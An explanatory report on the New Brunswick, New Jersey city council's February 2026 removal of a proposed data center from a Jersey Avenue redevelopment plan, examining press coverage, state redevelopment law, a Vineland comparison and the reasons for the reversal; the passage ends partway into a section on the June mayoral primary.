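# The cancelled AI data center in New Brunswick, New Jersey

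## The vote, the celebration and the video

On 18 February 2026, the New Brunswick city council removed data centers from the permitted uses for a 22-acre redevelopment site along Jersey Avenue and restored a requirement for a public park. Hundreds of people had come to City Hall that evening to oppose the data center. A climate group posted a video of them celebrating, which drew more than 3.2 million views on X. By April, newspapers in Malaysia and Taiwan were printing the story.

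New Brunswick is a city of around 57,000 people in Middlesex County, about forty miles from New York City. A mayor heads the city government, and at the time of the vote this was James Cahill, a Democrat. The city council passes local laws, including those that govern what owners may build on their land. The largest campus of Rutgers, the state university, is in New Brunswick and neighbouring Piscataway and has nearly 44,000 students. A 23-year-old resident told the news agency AFP that the area around Jersey Avenue is working-class and far from the hospitals and university buildings of the richer centre, in a report the Manchester Times ran as *New Jersey city spurns data center as defiance spreads*.

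A data center is a building full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Most of what people do online, including social media, shopping, banking and streaming, passes through one. The servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so they need constant cooling, and many operators use water for it. An AI data center is one built mainly to train AI models or run them for users. Both jobs depend on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A rack of GPUs draws several times the power of a rack of ordinary servers, so an AI data center usually needs more electricity per square foot. The two kinds of data center can look the same from the street, but they differ in the equipment inside and the customer who pays for it.

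The New Brunswick data center would have had 27,000 square feet of space, a little under half the area of an American football field.

### The evening at City Hall

The local television channel News 12 covered the dispute before the council met. In *City Council in New Brunswick is getting pushback on AI data center*, Keating (2026) reported that opponents feared that electricity and water bills nearby would double, and that workers had started clearing the land. Ben Dziobek, founder of the youth climate group Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN), complained to Keating that the site was meant for housing and parks, and that someone had slipped the data center in.

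It was a wet evening. *New Brunswick City Council cancels proposed data center*, a report by the Rutgers student radio station WRSU, describes one group of demonstrators in front of City Hall and another at the back entrance, waiting to get in and speak. The size of the crowd is uncertain. AFP reported more than 300 people for a room with barely 80 seats, without saying who had counted them, and WRSU reported hundreds. *New Brunswick Residents Win Fight Against Data Center*, from the property news site Jersey Digs, mentions only dozens left outside in the cold, which is hard to reconcile with 300 arrivals unless many stood inside the building or came and went. When people complained about the lack of space, council members told them the fire code limited how many they could admit, according to Knapp (2026) in *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash*, a report for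 the news site The Jersey Vindicator.

The council moved the redevelopment ordinance up its agenda because so many people wanted to speak on it. Before anyone from the public spoke, the council president, Manuel Castañeda, announced that the data center was cancelled. *New Brunswick Scraps AI Data Center Plan, Greenlights Park and 600 Apartments* (2026), from the local radio station Magic 98.3, describes the audience holding signs against the data center and breaking into applause. Daniel Dominguez, the city's director of planning, explained that the administration was asking the council to remove data centers from the redevelopment plan and to restore the park.

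The council then voted twice, 5–0 each time. It first amended the plan and then, after public comment, adopted the ordinance containing the amended plan. Dziobek ran outside to tell the people there. According to WRSU, the whole matter took less than an hour, and people inside and outside cheered when the amendment passed and stayed afterward.

Most of the people who spoke during public comment had come to oppose a data center that had already been cancelled. Several thanked the council and said they had nothing left to say. Those who thanked it included Bruce Morgan, president of the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Kevin Contigo, a youth soccer coach, who asked the council to make sure that the park would really be for local people. The plan sets aside 10% of its apartments (600 in most reports, 660 in Jersey Digs) as affordable housing, and some residents wanted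 20%. Officials replied that 22% of the city's housing was already affordable or subsidised, which is more than the state requires. Speakers also objected that they had learned of the data center only days before. Jersey Digs reported that the city had not published the text of the plan before the council first voted on it, on 4 February.

Jersey Digs, Knapp and AFP all put the announcement before the public comment. The Daily PoliticusUSA's *A Win Against Big Tech* gives a different order, quoting a local outlet, the Central Jerseyan, as reporting that speaker after speaker urged the council to reject the data center and that the council voted it down by the end of the meeting. But the same passage also places the meeting on a Tuesday, when it took place on a Wednesday. The council had decided, or the administration had decided for it, before any resident spoke at the meeting. If the crowd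 changed the result, it did so by turning up or through what its members had done in the previous nine days.

### The video

CRAN posted its video of the celebration on Thursday 19 February, according to *Local Officials Reject Proposed Data Center in New Brunswick, New Jersey* (Oladimeji, 2026), a short article on a data center trade website. Oladimeji credits the group with sharing the video but does not say who filmed it. The video shows the protesters outside cheering the news. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the crowd at the celebration chanted "The people united will never be defeated!" and that Dziobek shouted obscenities at Big Tech and private equity before declaring that it was "time to build communities, not data centers". CRAN's caption for the video credited the result to communities that "fight back against big tech and their billionaire private equity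 backers".

No technology company had appeared in the affair, but a viewer with no other information would think from the caption that a technology giant had tried to build in New Brunswick and that a crowd had stopped it. The caption's reference to private equity has more basis, because the land belongs to Amzak Capital Management, a family's private investment firm in Boca Raton, Florida. Amzak took the land over in September 2025 from owners who had failed to repay a $27.8 million loan.

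The post on X has had more than 3.2 million views and the one on Instagram more than 326,000 likes. Most of the likes must have come within two days of the group posting the video, since Oladimeji reported more than 300,000 on 21 February, though without naming the platform.

These numbers are large for a zoning decision, but 3.2 million is neither the number of people who saw the post nor the number of times anybody watched the video through. According to X's help page *About view counts*, anyone who is logged in and sees a post adds to its count, wherever on the site it appears and whether or not they follow the author. Someone who sees it on a laptop and again on a phone adds two, and authors who look at their own posts are counted too. The count leaves out people who see the post embedded in another website, as readers of news articles often do, so in that respect it is too low. *Media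 Studio Analytics* describes a stricter measure that X keeps for videos, which requires at least two seconds of watching with at least half of the player on the screen. The public count under a post has no such requirement.

The view count doesn't measure support either, since someone who paused briefly on the video and thought the protesters foolish counts as much as Dziobek. A like is better evidence of support because it takes a deliberate act, but it doesn't show where the person lives. Even if every resident of New Brunswick had liked the video, more than four in five likes would have come from elsewhere. The figures do show that the video drew attention from far outside the city.

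AFP cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 65% of Americans opposed having a data center in their own community. *Should New Jersey pause AI data center development?* (Krosnowski, 2026, News 12) reported a May Stockton University poll in which more than half of New Jersey residents opposed data center construction. Neither poll measured opinion in New Brunswick itself, but they suggest that the people cheering in the video were not a fringe.

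### How the press carried the story

The first reports were local and mostly about land use. Jersey Digs, WRSU and Knapp gave the park, the apartments and the complaints about secrecy at least as much space as the servers. National coverage began the day after the vote, when Common Dreams published an article that used quotations from the local news site Patch and opened with the council cancelling an "artificial intelligence data center". The Real News Network (2026) republished it. On 20 February Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group that had taken part in the campaign, released a statement titled *New Brunswick City Council Rejects Data Center* (2026). It described the city as the latest of a growing number to refuse data centers and noted that the group had been calling for a national moratorium (a temporary halt on building them) since October. The trade press followed within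 days.

AFP later reported from the city, and newspapers abroad carried the story. The Star in Malaysia ran it on 10 April as *New Jersey city spurns data centre as defiance spreads* (2026), and the Taipei Times (2026) printed it on 16 April. The report focused more on the interest the vote had attracted than on the vote itself. Charlie Kratovil, an organiser for Food & Water Watch who was also running for mayor, told the agency that people from around the country were asking how New Brunswick had done it. AFP added that Chandler, Arizona, and College Station, Texas, had rejected data centers the year before without drawing the same national attention.

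The video is the most obvious explanation for why New Brunswick drew more attention than Chandler, though nobody has tested the idea. The city's closeness to New York's newsrooms may also have helped. AFP lists a viral video, along with flyers on the Rutgers campus, among the things that brought people to the meeting. A video of the celebration could not have done that, so AFP either meant an earlier video or got the order of events wrong.

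Other errors appeared as the story spread beyond the city. The Manchester Times version introduces Kratovil as a candidate for mayor but calls him the mayor some paragraphs later, a mistake that is not in the Taipei Times version. The change from "removed data centers as a permitted use" to "cancelled the data center" is more consequential, because the second phrase implies that there was a particular data center to cancel.

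### Whether anyone had proposed a data center

Accounts conflict over how far plans for the data center had advanced. Tech Newsday's *New Jersey city blocks data center, opts for park* (2026) reported that nobody had filed a formal proposal and that the possibility of construction alone had roused residents. Food & Water Watch wrote that city officials had revealed, nine days before the vote, that a developer "had plans" for a 27,000-square-foot data center. AFP named the developer, reporting that Amzak "had planned to build its complex" on the site.

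Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a proposal. If the word means an application to put up a particular building, there seems to have been none. The owner would still have had to submit a site plan, the detailed design of a building on its plot, to the city's planning board, and Jersey Digs treats that step as yet to come for the whole site. City officials told Knapp that the data center was not final. In the statement that Magic 98.3 quoted, the city called its inclusion "uncertain" because the local electricity utility, Public Service Electric & Gas (PSE&G), would have had to approve the need for it.

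The case for a proposal is stronger if the word means only that somebody intended to build. A figure as specific as 27,000 square feet usually means that somebody has thought about the building. Jersey Digs obtained the text of the redevelopment plan through a public records request and found no specific square footage for individual buildings, so the figure probably came from someone's more detailed scheme. Dominguez also told the meeting, in Jersey Digs' paraphrase, that the data center was there to accommodate the "economic liability" of redeveloping the site. The phrase is unclear, but it most likely means that the project needed the income, which would imply that somebody had worked out the finances.

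The city had just reversed itself in front of an angry crowd and had reason to present the data center as tentative, while the campaigners who defeated it had reason to present it as settled. Neither side disputes that the draft plan before the council listed data centers as a permitted use (a kind of building that the rules for a site allow), that the figure of 27,000 square feet was public before the vote, and that no one had named a company that would operate the data center or rent space in it.

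AFP went further than this in its sentence about Amzak. Amzak owned the land, so it is the natural firm to suspect. But Jersey Digs got no reply when it asked the firm for comment, and reported that neither the firm nor the city had made clear who was leading the redevelopment. AFP may have had its own source, but it did not name one. When the council cancelled permission to build a data center, someone apparently wanted to use that permission, but no one had yet applied to do so.

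The land looked much the same afterwards. In April, AFP's reporter found rubble on a vacant lot. In May, Krosnowski described an inactive construction zone that "could perhaps become a public park".

### The label "AI"

News 12 used the term "AI data center" before the council met, and Magic 98.3 and Common Dreams used it afterwards. None of the three named an AI company, a type of chip or an amount of electricity. The term does not appear in Food & Water Watch's statement, though the group had good reason to use it, or in the accounts of the vote by WRSU and Jersey Digs. Dominguez also left out "AI" when speaking to the council about data centers.

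A data center in Vineland, in southern New Jersey, shows what evidence for the "AI" label would look like. The Gleaner, a Rutgers student newspaper, reported in *What Does the New Data Center Approved in Vineland Mean* that the building is to hold thousands of GPUs and that the public can follow its progress through announcements from Nebius, a company that sells computing power for AI. The New Brunswick project had no such chips and no such company.

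The "AI" label is plausible, but so far nobody has produced evidence that it fits this building. The best argument for it is the date. In 2026 AI was behind much of the demand for new data centers, so a developer who added one to a housing scheme may well have had AI customers in mind. The building's size does not settle the question. By Magic 98.3's figures, the average data center in New Jersey is more than five times as large as the one in New Brunswick would have been, which makes a big center for training models unlikely, but an operator can fit many GPUs into 27,000 square feet if there is enough power. The owner, Amzak, invests in telecommunications as well as real estate, which might suggest an ordinary center for network traffic, but that is only a guess.

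## How the redevelopment plan allowed a data center and how the council removed it

In New Jersey, a town's zoning ordinance usually determines what an owner may build. Where the town has designated an area for redevelopment, a redevelopment plan can replace the zoning or add to it. The plan is also an ordinance, but it can cover a single site and permit uses that the old zoning forbade. New Brunswick had such a plan for Jersey Avenue from 2020. In February 2026, the council considered a new version that allowed a data center, but removed that use before the new version became law. Going by published accounts, a data center was therefore never legal on the site.

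### The steps and who hears about them

The procedure under the Local Redevelopment and Housing Law of 1992 starts with an area of land rather than a building. *Powers of municipality, planning board* (2023), a section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, allows a council to order an investigation of an area, find that it needs redevelopment, and adopt a plan for it. A council can also find that an area needs "rehabilitation", a separate designation that allows the same kind of plan.

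To designate a redevelopment area, the council first passes a resolution asking the planning board to investigate. The board maps the area, attaches its reasons and holds a hearing. *Investigation for determination as redevelopment area, public hearing, notice* (2023), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, requires the town to publish notice of the hearing in a newspaper once a week for two weeks. The town must also mail the notice, at least ten days ahead, to the owner of every parcel inside the area, but not to neighbors outside it. After the hearing, the board makes a recommendation and the council decides by another resolution. The town then has ten days to write to the owners again, and to anyone who filed a written objection and gave an address. Opponents have 45 days to ask the Superior Court to review the designation.

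At this stage, people argue about whether the land is run-down enough to qualify. Nobody has to say what will replace the old buildings, which often isn't known yet.

*Adoption of redevelopment plan* (2023), also in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, covers the next step, the plan itself, which must set out the proposed land uses and building requirements. The council normally introduces the plan as an ordinance and votes on it at a first reading. The planning board then has up to 45 days to report on it, particularly on whether it fits the master plan, the town's long-term scheme for its land. After that, the council holds a public hearing and votes a second time. A majority of the council's full membership can adopt a plan that contradicts the master plan, and can overrule the board if the council records its reasons in the minutes. The council can skip the board's separate review if it asked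 the board to write the redevelopment plan.

The town has to give only the same notice of the hearing and vote as it would for any other ordinance. In practice, this is a short legal notice with the ordinance's title and the hearing date. The town does not have to write to the landowners or anyone else. The same rule applies to every later amendment of the plan.

A developer applies for site plan approval only after all this. According to the Pinelands Alliance's *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole*, residents within 200 feet get no individual notice when a council adopts or amends a redevelopment plan. They get it only when someone files an application for a specific project, and by then officials often tell them they are too late because the rules already allow the project.

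The Alliance is a conservation group for the Pinelands, a protected forest region in southern New Jersey, and it campaigns against data centers there. Its dates for Monroe Township, in the same region, illustrate the complaint. Monroe's council added data centers to the permitted uses of a redevelopment site on 12 March 2025. People living within 200 feet got certified letters on 23 December, more than nine months later, about a planning board meeting on 8 January. Even then, the application was for warehouses. In an earlier Monroe dispute, over warehouses and townhouses, the only public warning of the decisive ordinance was a newspaper notice that cost $64.64 and described an "overlay zoning district", a term an untrained reader would probably not have connected with warehouses.

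The legislature wrote the exemption deliberately, so "loophole" is not quite the right word. The clause on notice begins by setting aside the Municipal Land Use Law, the state's general planning statute, which would be pointless if that law never required more notice. Once a plan permits a use, a later hearing on a specific building usually can't change much. This weakens the defence that a plan is only an outline and that neighbours will get a letter and a hearing when a building is proposed.

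State lawmakers have tried to give the public earlier warning. A bill from the 2024–25 session, *NJ A894*, would have required councils to authorise the first investigation by ordinance instead of by resolution, which would have meant a public hearing before the investigation began. A law enacted in 2025 required the state to set up, by 1 March 2026, a web page linking to every public body's legal notices. The page was still under construction in August, according to the Pinelands Alliance. Even with the page, residents would have to look for the notice and know what an overlay district was.

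### What the same procedure produced in Vineland

Vineland, the southern New Jersey city with the 300-megawatt AI data center, also used a redevelopment plan. Most residents who objected did so at the last step.

The Pinelands Alliance traces the project to 2017, when the city council voted to have a plan prepared for an area that included former sand mines. A 2020 ordinance provided for "outdoor amusement" such as a golf course. A 2023 amendment added more land and more uses, including distilleries and cigar lounges, but still did not mention data centers. On 8 August 2024, the planning board approved a twelve-year, four-phase scheme for data centers with a total floor area of 2,647,628 square feet. The golf course had only just been built, and it hosted an event for a local chamber of commerce two months after the approval.

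Nebius announced the 300-megawatt project in March 2025, and construction started in the following months. The Gleaner puts 300 megawatts at nearly double what the whole city uses now. In July 2025 the planning board approved a revised design with three extra buildings for generating power. The board's conditions included lawn irrigation and a request for 36 shade trees along nearby avenues.

The Alliance's timeline is missing the most important step, since it lists no ordinance that made data centers a permitted use. Yet members of the planning board later defended the project by saying that local zoning allowed it. Either the council passed an ordinance that the timeline leaves out, or the board read an existing category broadly enough to cover a data center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that the city council had approved the project more than a year earlier, which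 could refer to a missing ordinance or loosely describe the planning board's vote. Without knowing which, it is hard to tell how much warning an attentive resident of Vineland could have had.

The city held a public meeting after construction had begun. The Inquirer reported that one resident asked why the city could not have held it before construction and said, "You kind of took our voice away." The developer, a French company called DataOne, published its environmental impact statement on 24 February 2026. By then, according to the Pinelands Alliance, part of the data center was already running.

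Later in the year the planning board considered a second phase, with fuel cells to generate electricity on site and a tank for 1.5 million gallons of liquefied natural gas. A couple of hundred people came to the six-hour hearing, according to *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*, by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY. Dozens asked the board to vote no, and no member of the public spoke in favour. Towards midnight the board approved the plan 8–1. John Casadia, who voted against it, believed that DataOne had not been open with the public and wanted a thorough investigation of the environmental effects. The other members argued that they should approve the plan because the zoning permitted it and it needed no variance (an exception from the zoning rules).

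The Vineland crowd was almost as large as the one in New Brunswick, but it came before a board that was deciding whether a design followed existing rules. New Brunswick's council was still writing its rules when residents came to its meeting. Vineland also had a half-finished building and a customer, Microsoft, with a contract worth more than $17 billion, and it is far from certain that its council would have refused the project at an earlier hearing.

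### Jersey Avenue before the data center

The New Brunswick site consists of four lots on Jersey Avenue between Sandford Street and Railroad Avenue. It has a railway on one side and homes on another, and WRSU reports that a middle school is next door. AFP's report in the Taipei Times calls the site a former automotive plant, while Jersey Digs describes warehouses there. In its statement to Magic 98.3, the city listed "unsafe, dilapidated, obsolescent, vacant and abandoned structures that have blighted the neighborhood". The phrase "blighted the neighborhood" is close to legal language, since the state treats a designated redevelopment area as a "blighted area" under its constitution.

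The 2020 redevelopment plan required a public park. The city must have designated the land for redevelopment by then, because the law allows such plans only for designated areas. In 2022, the city's housing authority named Jersey Ave NB Urban Renewal LLC as the redeveloper, the firm with the right to carry out the plan, according to a TAPinto New Brunswick report cited by Jersey Digs. The company was to invest $170 million in three buildings with about 220 apartments, 1,160 parking spaces, 146,000 square feet of offices, 18,000 square feet of coworking space and 8,000 square feet of shops. Dominguez, the planning director, told the February meeting that the city and the developer had also agreed on a long-term tax exemption in 2022.

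None of it was built. The owners, several companies based in Lakewood, New Jersey, failed to repay a $27.8 million loan that was due in March 2023. In September 2025, they gave up the land through a deed in lieu of foreclosure, in which a borrower hands over the property so that the lender doesn't have to go to court for it. County records show that Amzak took control of all four lots.

The new plan had about three times as many apartments as the 2022 scheme and replaced most of the office space with small warehouses for start-up businesses. The poor market for offices since the pandemic would explain the change, though that is a guess. The data center would have taken up 27,000 square feet, about a sixth of the space that the 2022 scheme gave to offices and coworking.

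According to Jersey Digs, Dominguez gave "economic liability" as the reason for including the data center, but "liability" may well be a mishearing of "viability". Business Insider's *Big Tech wants more data centers* (2026) gives a second explanation from Dominguez, that the aim was to "diversify the commercial development site" and that the data center was "not critical to the project". The two explanations are compatible if the data center would have helped the project's finances without being essential to them. The second makes it less likely that the whole project depended on the data center's income.

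The status of the tax exemption is less clear. The city agreed to it for a smaller project, with a developer that seems to have since lost the land. Jersey Digs suggests the exemption may help get the new project built, but the wording of the 2022 agreement probably determines whether Amzak can use it and whether it covers 660 apartments.

### Fourteen days in February

The city did not publish the text of the Jersey Avenue plan before its first reading on 4 February. It handled a redevelopment plan for the Antioch Church site in the same way. The council gave that plan its first reading on the same day and adopted it two weeks later. According to Jersey Digs' *Antioch Church Redevelopment Plan in New Brunswick Moves Forward*, residents could not read it until the planning department released it a week before the final vote. The secrecy about Jersey Avenue was therefore probably the city's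 habit and not a special effort to hide a data center, though it still kept people living near the site from reading the plan before the first reading.

Food & Water Watch says the data center was disclosed nine days before the vote, which would be 9 February. The planning board met that day. An automatically generated web page, *New Brunswick Planning Board Meeting 2 9 2026*, lists a recording from the meeting titled "Planning Board Recommends Changes to Failed Jersey Ave. Plan". The page is a poor source and a title alone is weak evidence, but the date fits, and the city thanked the board for its input in a statement after the vote. It seems likely that the data center was disclosed during the board's review, between the two readings.

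The title is ambiguous about what the board wanted. "Failed" presumably refers to the 2020 plan. If so, the "changes" are the new plan itself and the board was endorsing it, perhaps with the data center included. The title could also mean that the board asked for alterations. The council's minutes should help settle this, since the law requires a council that departs from the board's recommendations to record why. WRSU notes that the city keeps meeting records on its website and that a video of the council meeting is on YouTube.

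The council adopted the plan fourteen days after it was introduced. The law gives a planning board up to 45 days for its report but sets no minimum, and New Brunswick's board seems to have reviewed the plan in five. Residents had reason to tell the council that the process was rushed, but they still had time to attend a hearing at which the council could change the plan.

Council members made that change on 18 February, when Dominguez, quoted by Business Insider, asked them to "reinsert the requirement" for a park from the earlier plan.

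### What the amended plan contains

The adopted plan covers only the 22 acres. Jersey Digs reports that four of those acres must become a public park. The redeveloper must grant an easement for it, a legal right to use land that someone else owns, so the park may remain private property with public access. The plan puts apartment buildings on the northern lots and commercial buildings on the southern ones, and limits all buildings to four storeys.

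Only WRSU's account of the vote mentions the developer paying for parks elsewhere. It says that the amended plan provides for a park again, but also that the developer "instead" gives the city money for parks nearby. These statements contradict each other. WRSU was summarising a city statement and most likely reversed its two halves. If so, the draft of 4 February let the developer pay for parks nearby, and the amendment replaced the payment with a park on the site. That fits Dominguez's request to "reinsert" the requirement and the four acres in the text. Keating, reporting before the meeting, did list a park alongside the data center, but that list may have come from the older plan.

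The 10% share comes to 60 or 66 affordable apartments, depending on which count of the total is right. The residents who asked for 20% therefore wanted about 60 more. By the city's own count, New Brunswick has more than 3,750 affordable or subsidised units.

Officials had a reasonable case for requiring fewer affordable units than usual. Dominguez said the city didn't ask for the usual 20% because it had already exceeded its state obligation, and officials told Magic 98.3 that another 561 affordable units were on the way, which would raise the affordable share of the city's housing from 22% to 25%. The city also described the whole project as "workforce housing" for people who cannot afford the new buildings downtown, which implies that even the market-rate apartments should be fairly cheap. But the published terms don't cap the rent of those apartments, which make up 90% of the project.

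Anne Norris, who has lived in the city for 16 years, made a different argument. Norris's children went to public schools where nobody paid for lunch because so many families were below the poverty line, and Norris did not think a 10% share of affordable apartments was enough for a city like that. Meeting the state obligation does not answer this objection, because the obligation doesn't measure how many people in New Brunswick need a cheaper home. Doubling the share might not be enough either, because the plan reserves the affordable apartments for households earning 60% of the area's median income, and a rent set for them can still be too high for a family in poverty. Under the law, a redevelopment plan "may include" affordable housing, so the decision was the council's, and it kept the 10%.

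Jersey Digs describes the plan as a conceptual outline, and the vote did not approve any buildings. When the owner files a site plan, neighbours within 200 feet should get letters about the apartments and warehouses.

A data center would have faced the same site plan review and, by the city's account, a decision by PSE&G on whether there was a need for it. The city probably meant a study of whether the electric utility's network could supply the building, since a utility would ordinarily assess that rather than whether the town needs the customer. The redevelopment law's rules for adopting a plan give the utility no role. The study would have been a real hurdle for a building with a large electrical load, but it would have come after the council had made the data center legal.

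### The site and the city since the vote

The rubble that AFP's reporter saw in April and the idle construction zone that News 12 described in May are most likely left over from the clearing work that Keating reported on the day of the vote. The apartments would also have required clearing the old structures, so this work is not evidence that anyone had started on a data center. Jersey Digs warned that construction could be years away, given that the 2020 plan had produced nothing. The four-acre park is a condition of the development, so the neighbourhood could wait some time for it.

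New Brunswick does not appear to have banned data centers citywide. More than 120 New Jersey towns had done so by early December 2026, according to *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026). They include two nearby municipalities with similar names, North Brunswick and East Brunswick, whose bans are covered in Insider NJ's *North Brunswick, East Brunswick, and Stafford Township Ban Data Centers*. *AI Data Centers*, a guide from ANJEC, an association of the state's local environmental commissions, links to model ordinances for a ban and for two milder options, a moratorium and rules on where data centers may go. The New Brunswick council's vote was narrower than any of these. In April, Mayor Cahill told AFP that data centers were critical to modern economies and that communities were "grappling with how to integrate them locally", which did not suggest he was preparing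 a ban.

If Amzak or a later owner wanted a data center on Jersey Avenue, the administration could also propose another amendment to allow it. The council could adopt the amendment after two readings and a planning board report, without sending a letter to anyone nearby. Reversing the decision in February cost the city little because no one had applied to build and the permission had never taken effect. Monroe's council left its permission in place for a year before repealing it, and the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that the developer there is suing for more than $300 million.

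## How opponents organised in nine days and why the council gave way

Opponents had nine days between the disclosure of the data center on 9 February and the vote that would have made it legal. Their campaign best explains why the city reversed course when it did. The city probably gave way so quickly because it had little at stake in the data center, although the park it restored at the same meeting looks like a larger concession.

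### The groups and the turnout

No published account traces how the news spread. Charlie Kratovil was probably among the first to hear it, because he was Food & Water Watch's senior organiser for central New Jersey and a long-standing critic of the city government. Biryukov (2018), in *Cahill beats Kratovil*, a report on an earlier mayoral election, described him as an activist who edited a community newspaper. He would be likely to follow the planning board, but it is only a guess that the alarm started that way. It is even less clear how the local NAACP learned of the plan.

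Local organisers had arguments and allies before the New Brunswick campaign began. By Food & Water Watch's own count, more than 250 organisations had already joined its call for a national moratorium. CRAN provided speakers for the demonstration. NJ Build Up Resistance Now (BURN), another activist group, urged people to voice their opposition, WRSU reported.

The organisers seem to have filled the building mainly through their own publicity. AFP's report in the Manchester Times mentions flyers all over the city and especially at Rutgers, where the spring term was under way. The flyers would explain how word reached many of the students. News coverage probably brought few people, since Keating's report for News 12, which mentioned that CRAN members planned to attend, is timestamped 5:52 pm on the day of the vote, too late for most viewers to change their plans.

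The crowd included young people and people from outside the city, so it was not a cross-section of New Brunswick's voters. In the Food & Water Watch statement, Kratovil thanked "the surrounding communities who came out to support our efforts" and remarked on how many young people had turned up. Kratovil had little reason to invent help from outside the city, since the other side could use it to dismiss the crowd. John Hsu, a candidate for Congress, also attended and told WRSU that technology companies had gained undue influence in politics. Nobody has reported how many of the about 300 people there could vote in New Brunswick, which makes it hard to judge how much the council had to fear from them.

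The people left outside chanted against the data center as the meeting opened, and residents complained that those without a seat could not hear it. The meeting was tense at times even after the good news, and Jersey Digs reported that Castañeda, the council president, repeatedly interrupted speakers to tell them to keep to the redevelopment plan. According to Knapp, Dan Blanco, a resident and doctoral student in environmental science, praised the vote and asked officials to work more closely with residents and university researchers on future projects.

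### What they objected to

Utility bills were the most widely reported objection. Some residents feared their bills would double, and several speakers at the meeting linked the data center to the state's already rising electricity prices. Dziobek told Keating that the building's water use would be "off the charts". Speakers at the demonstration also warned of pollution, water shortages, rolling blackouts and possible health problems.

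These are the usual charges against data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts. The reports quote nobody who had worked out what a 27,000-square-foot building would use, and nobody outside the project could have done so with much confidence, because no one had published its expected electrical load. Knapp reported that some opponents answered the point about size by telling the council that even a modest data center adds to a cumulative burden. That is a reasonable argument for a statewide policy but a weaker reason to refuse this building, whose share of the burden might have been very small.

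Opponents also objected to the location. A Rutgers student whom Knapp identifies only as Lauren argued that infrastructure like this often ends up in communities with fewer resources to absorb its effects. The resident who spoke to AFP made much the same point, saying the site was in a working-class area, far from the richer centre. Common Dreams quoted Morgan, the NAACP president, as saying data centers would "take resources from the community". This objection depends on the building harming the area around it in some way, but not necessarily by raising bills.

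Brandon Guillebeaux, a longtime resident, told AFP that the data center would have been worth it if it had brought thousands of jobs, "but this was only going to be a few." An offer of more jobs could have won him over, but it would not have satisfied Dziobek, who wanted housing and parks on the site and a pause on data centers generally.

Noise, a common complaint about data centers elsewhere, does not appear in reports of the February campaign. A resident brought it to the council in July, presenting a congressman's letter that listed noise, light and diesel generators among the problems. The July account comes from GatherGov's *New Brunswick, New Jersey Development News* (2026), a machine-written summary of council meetings, so its details may be inaccurate.

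Several speakers also complained that the process was rushed. Removing the data center did not resolve that complaint, because the council adopted the rest of the plan that same evening. People concerned about the apartments or the warehouses had had no more warning than those concerned about the data center.

### Why the administration changed its mind

The administration asked for the amendment before public comment began, but it may have decided to do so only hours earlier. When News 12 published its report, the data center was still in the plan as far as its reporter knew, and many of the people who arrived that evening expected a fight. If officials had decided days before, they could have announced it and avoided a packed chamber and a crowd chanting outside. A late decision, made when the campaign was already well under way, is the likelier explanation for their silence, though they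 may have had another reason to keep quiet, such as wanting the council to make the announcement.

In a statement quoted by Magic 98.3, the city said it appreciated "the input received from the planning board and the public" but did not indicate which had mattered more.

The board may have prompted the change. If so, it would have recommended removing the data center, or restoring the park, when it met on 9 February, and the administration might have made the change even if no one had come to object. The ambiguous title of the meeting's recording leaves that open. The administration's silence again counts against this explanation. It had nine days to tell residents that the board had advised against the data center, and doing so would have calmed most of the protest. If the board did give that advice, the campaign deserves less credit than it has received.

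Dominguez told Business Insider that the data center was "not critical to the project". That explains why the city could drop it, but not why it did so on 18 February. The data center was presumably no more critical on 4 February, when the council passed the plan at first reading with data centers among the permitted uses, so something else probably changed in the two weeks between.

The city's point about electricity has the same weakness. PSE&G's approval was already uncertain when the administration added data centers to the plan, and no one has reported that the utility made a decision or raised a new difficulty before the second vote. Uncertainty about power is also a strange reason to remove a permitted use, because the city could have kept the permission and left the developer to find out whether PSE&G would supply the building. If the utility had refused, the permission would have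 gone unused.

Neither explanation accounts for the park. Common Dreams reported that the park would go where the data center would have stood, but the park's four acres are about 174,000 square feet, more than six times the data center's floor area. Even with parking and outdoor equipment, the data center would probably have needed much less land. The council therefore made two separate changes, and the park may well have cost the owner more, since four of the 22 acres can no longer be built on. Doubts about the power supply would not explain restoring a park. Public pressure might, since Dziobek had complained about losing the park as well as about the data center. The planning board may also have wanted its old requirement back. The concession would be smaller if the draft already included some kind of park.

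Residents also asked that evening, in front of the same crowd, for 20% of the apartments to be affordable instead of 10%. The council conceded nothing, which suggests that the size of the crowd was not enough to move it. The housing demand became prominent only after the data center had been dropped, so the administration had not spent nine days watching opposition to the 10% figure build. Doubling the share would also have reduced the rent from about 60 apartments. The pressure seems to have worked where officials had some warning of it and could accept the consequences of giving in.

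A crowd had changed a land-use decision in New Brunswick before. New Brunswick Today's *In Epic Upset, Community Opposition Defeats Controversial Plan for Mine Street* (2015) covers a 52-unit building proposed as a joint venture with DEVCO, the non-profit builder that redeveloped much of the downtown. A city board rejected it, with the chair, Suzanne Sicora Ludwig, casting the deciding vote. David Gross, another board member, then told the opponents, "If you were not here, more than likely, that proposal would have gone through." His remark is direct evidence of the crowd's influence, and the accounts of February 2026 contain no similar admission from a council member or official. The comparison is limited because the 2015 opponents won at the board's vote, whereas the administration in 2026 gave way before the hearing. The 2015 result was also rare. New Brunswick Today, which Kratovil edited,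 could recall no other DEVCO project that had failed to win over either of the city's land-use boards.

Emails among officials between 9 and 18 February would probably reveal more than the video of the meeting, and a public records request might produce them. They could show when the administration decided, and whether it had heard from the owner or PSE&G before deciding. Without them, public pressure remains the most likely trigger, because it is the only thing known to have changed between the two votes and it fits both the late timing and the return of the park. The low stakes and the doubtful power supply help explain why so little pressure was enough.

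### Cahill, Kratovil and the June primary

The pressure may have been partly electoral. Mayor Cahill, first elected in 1990, was seeking a tenth term, and the Democratic primary on 2 June was fifteen weeks away. His challenger, Kratovil, was an organiser of the campaign against the data center. Three Cahill-backed council members were also defending their seats. If the council had approved the data center, Kratovil could have campaigned on the issue all spring.

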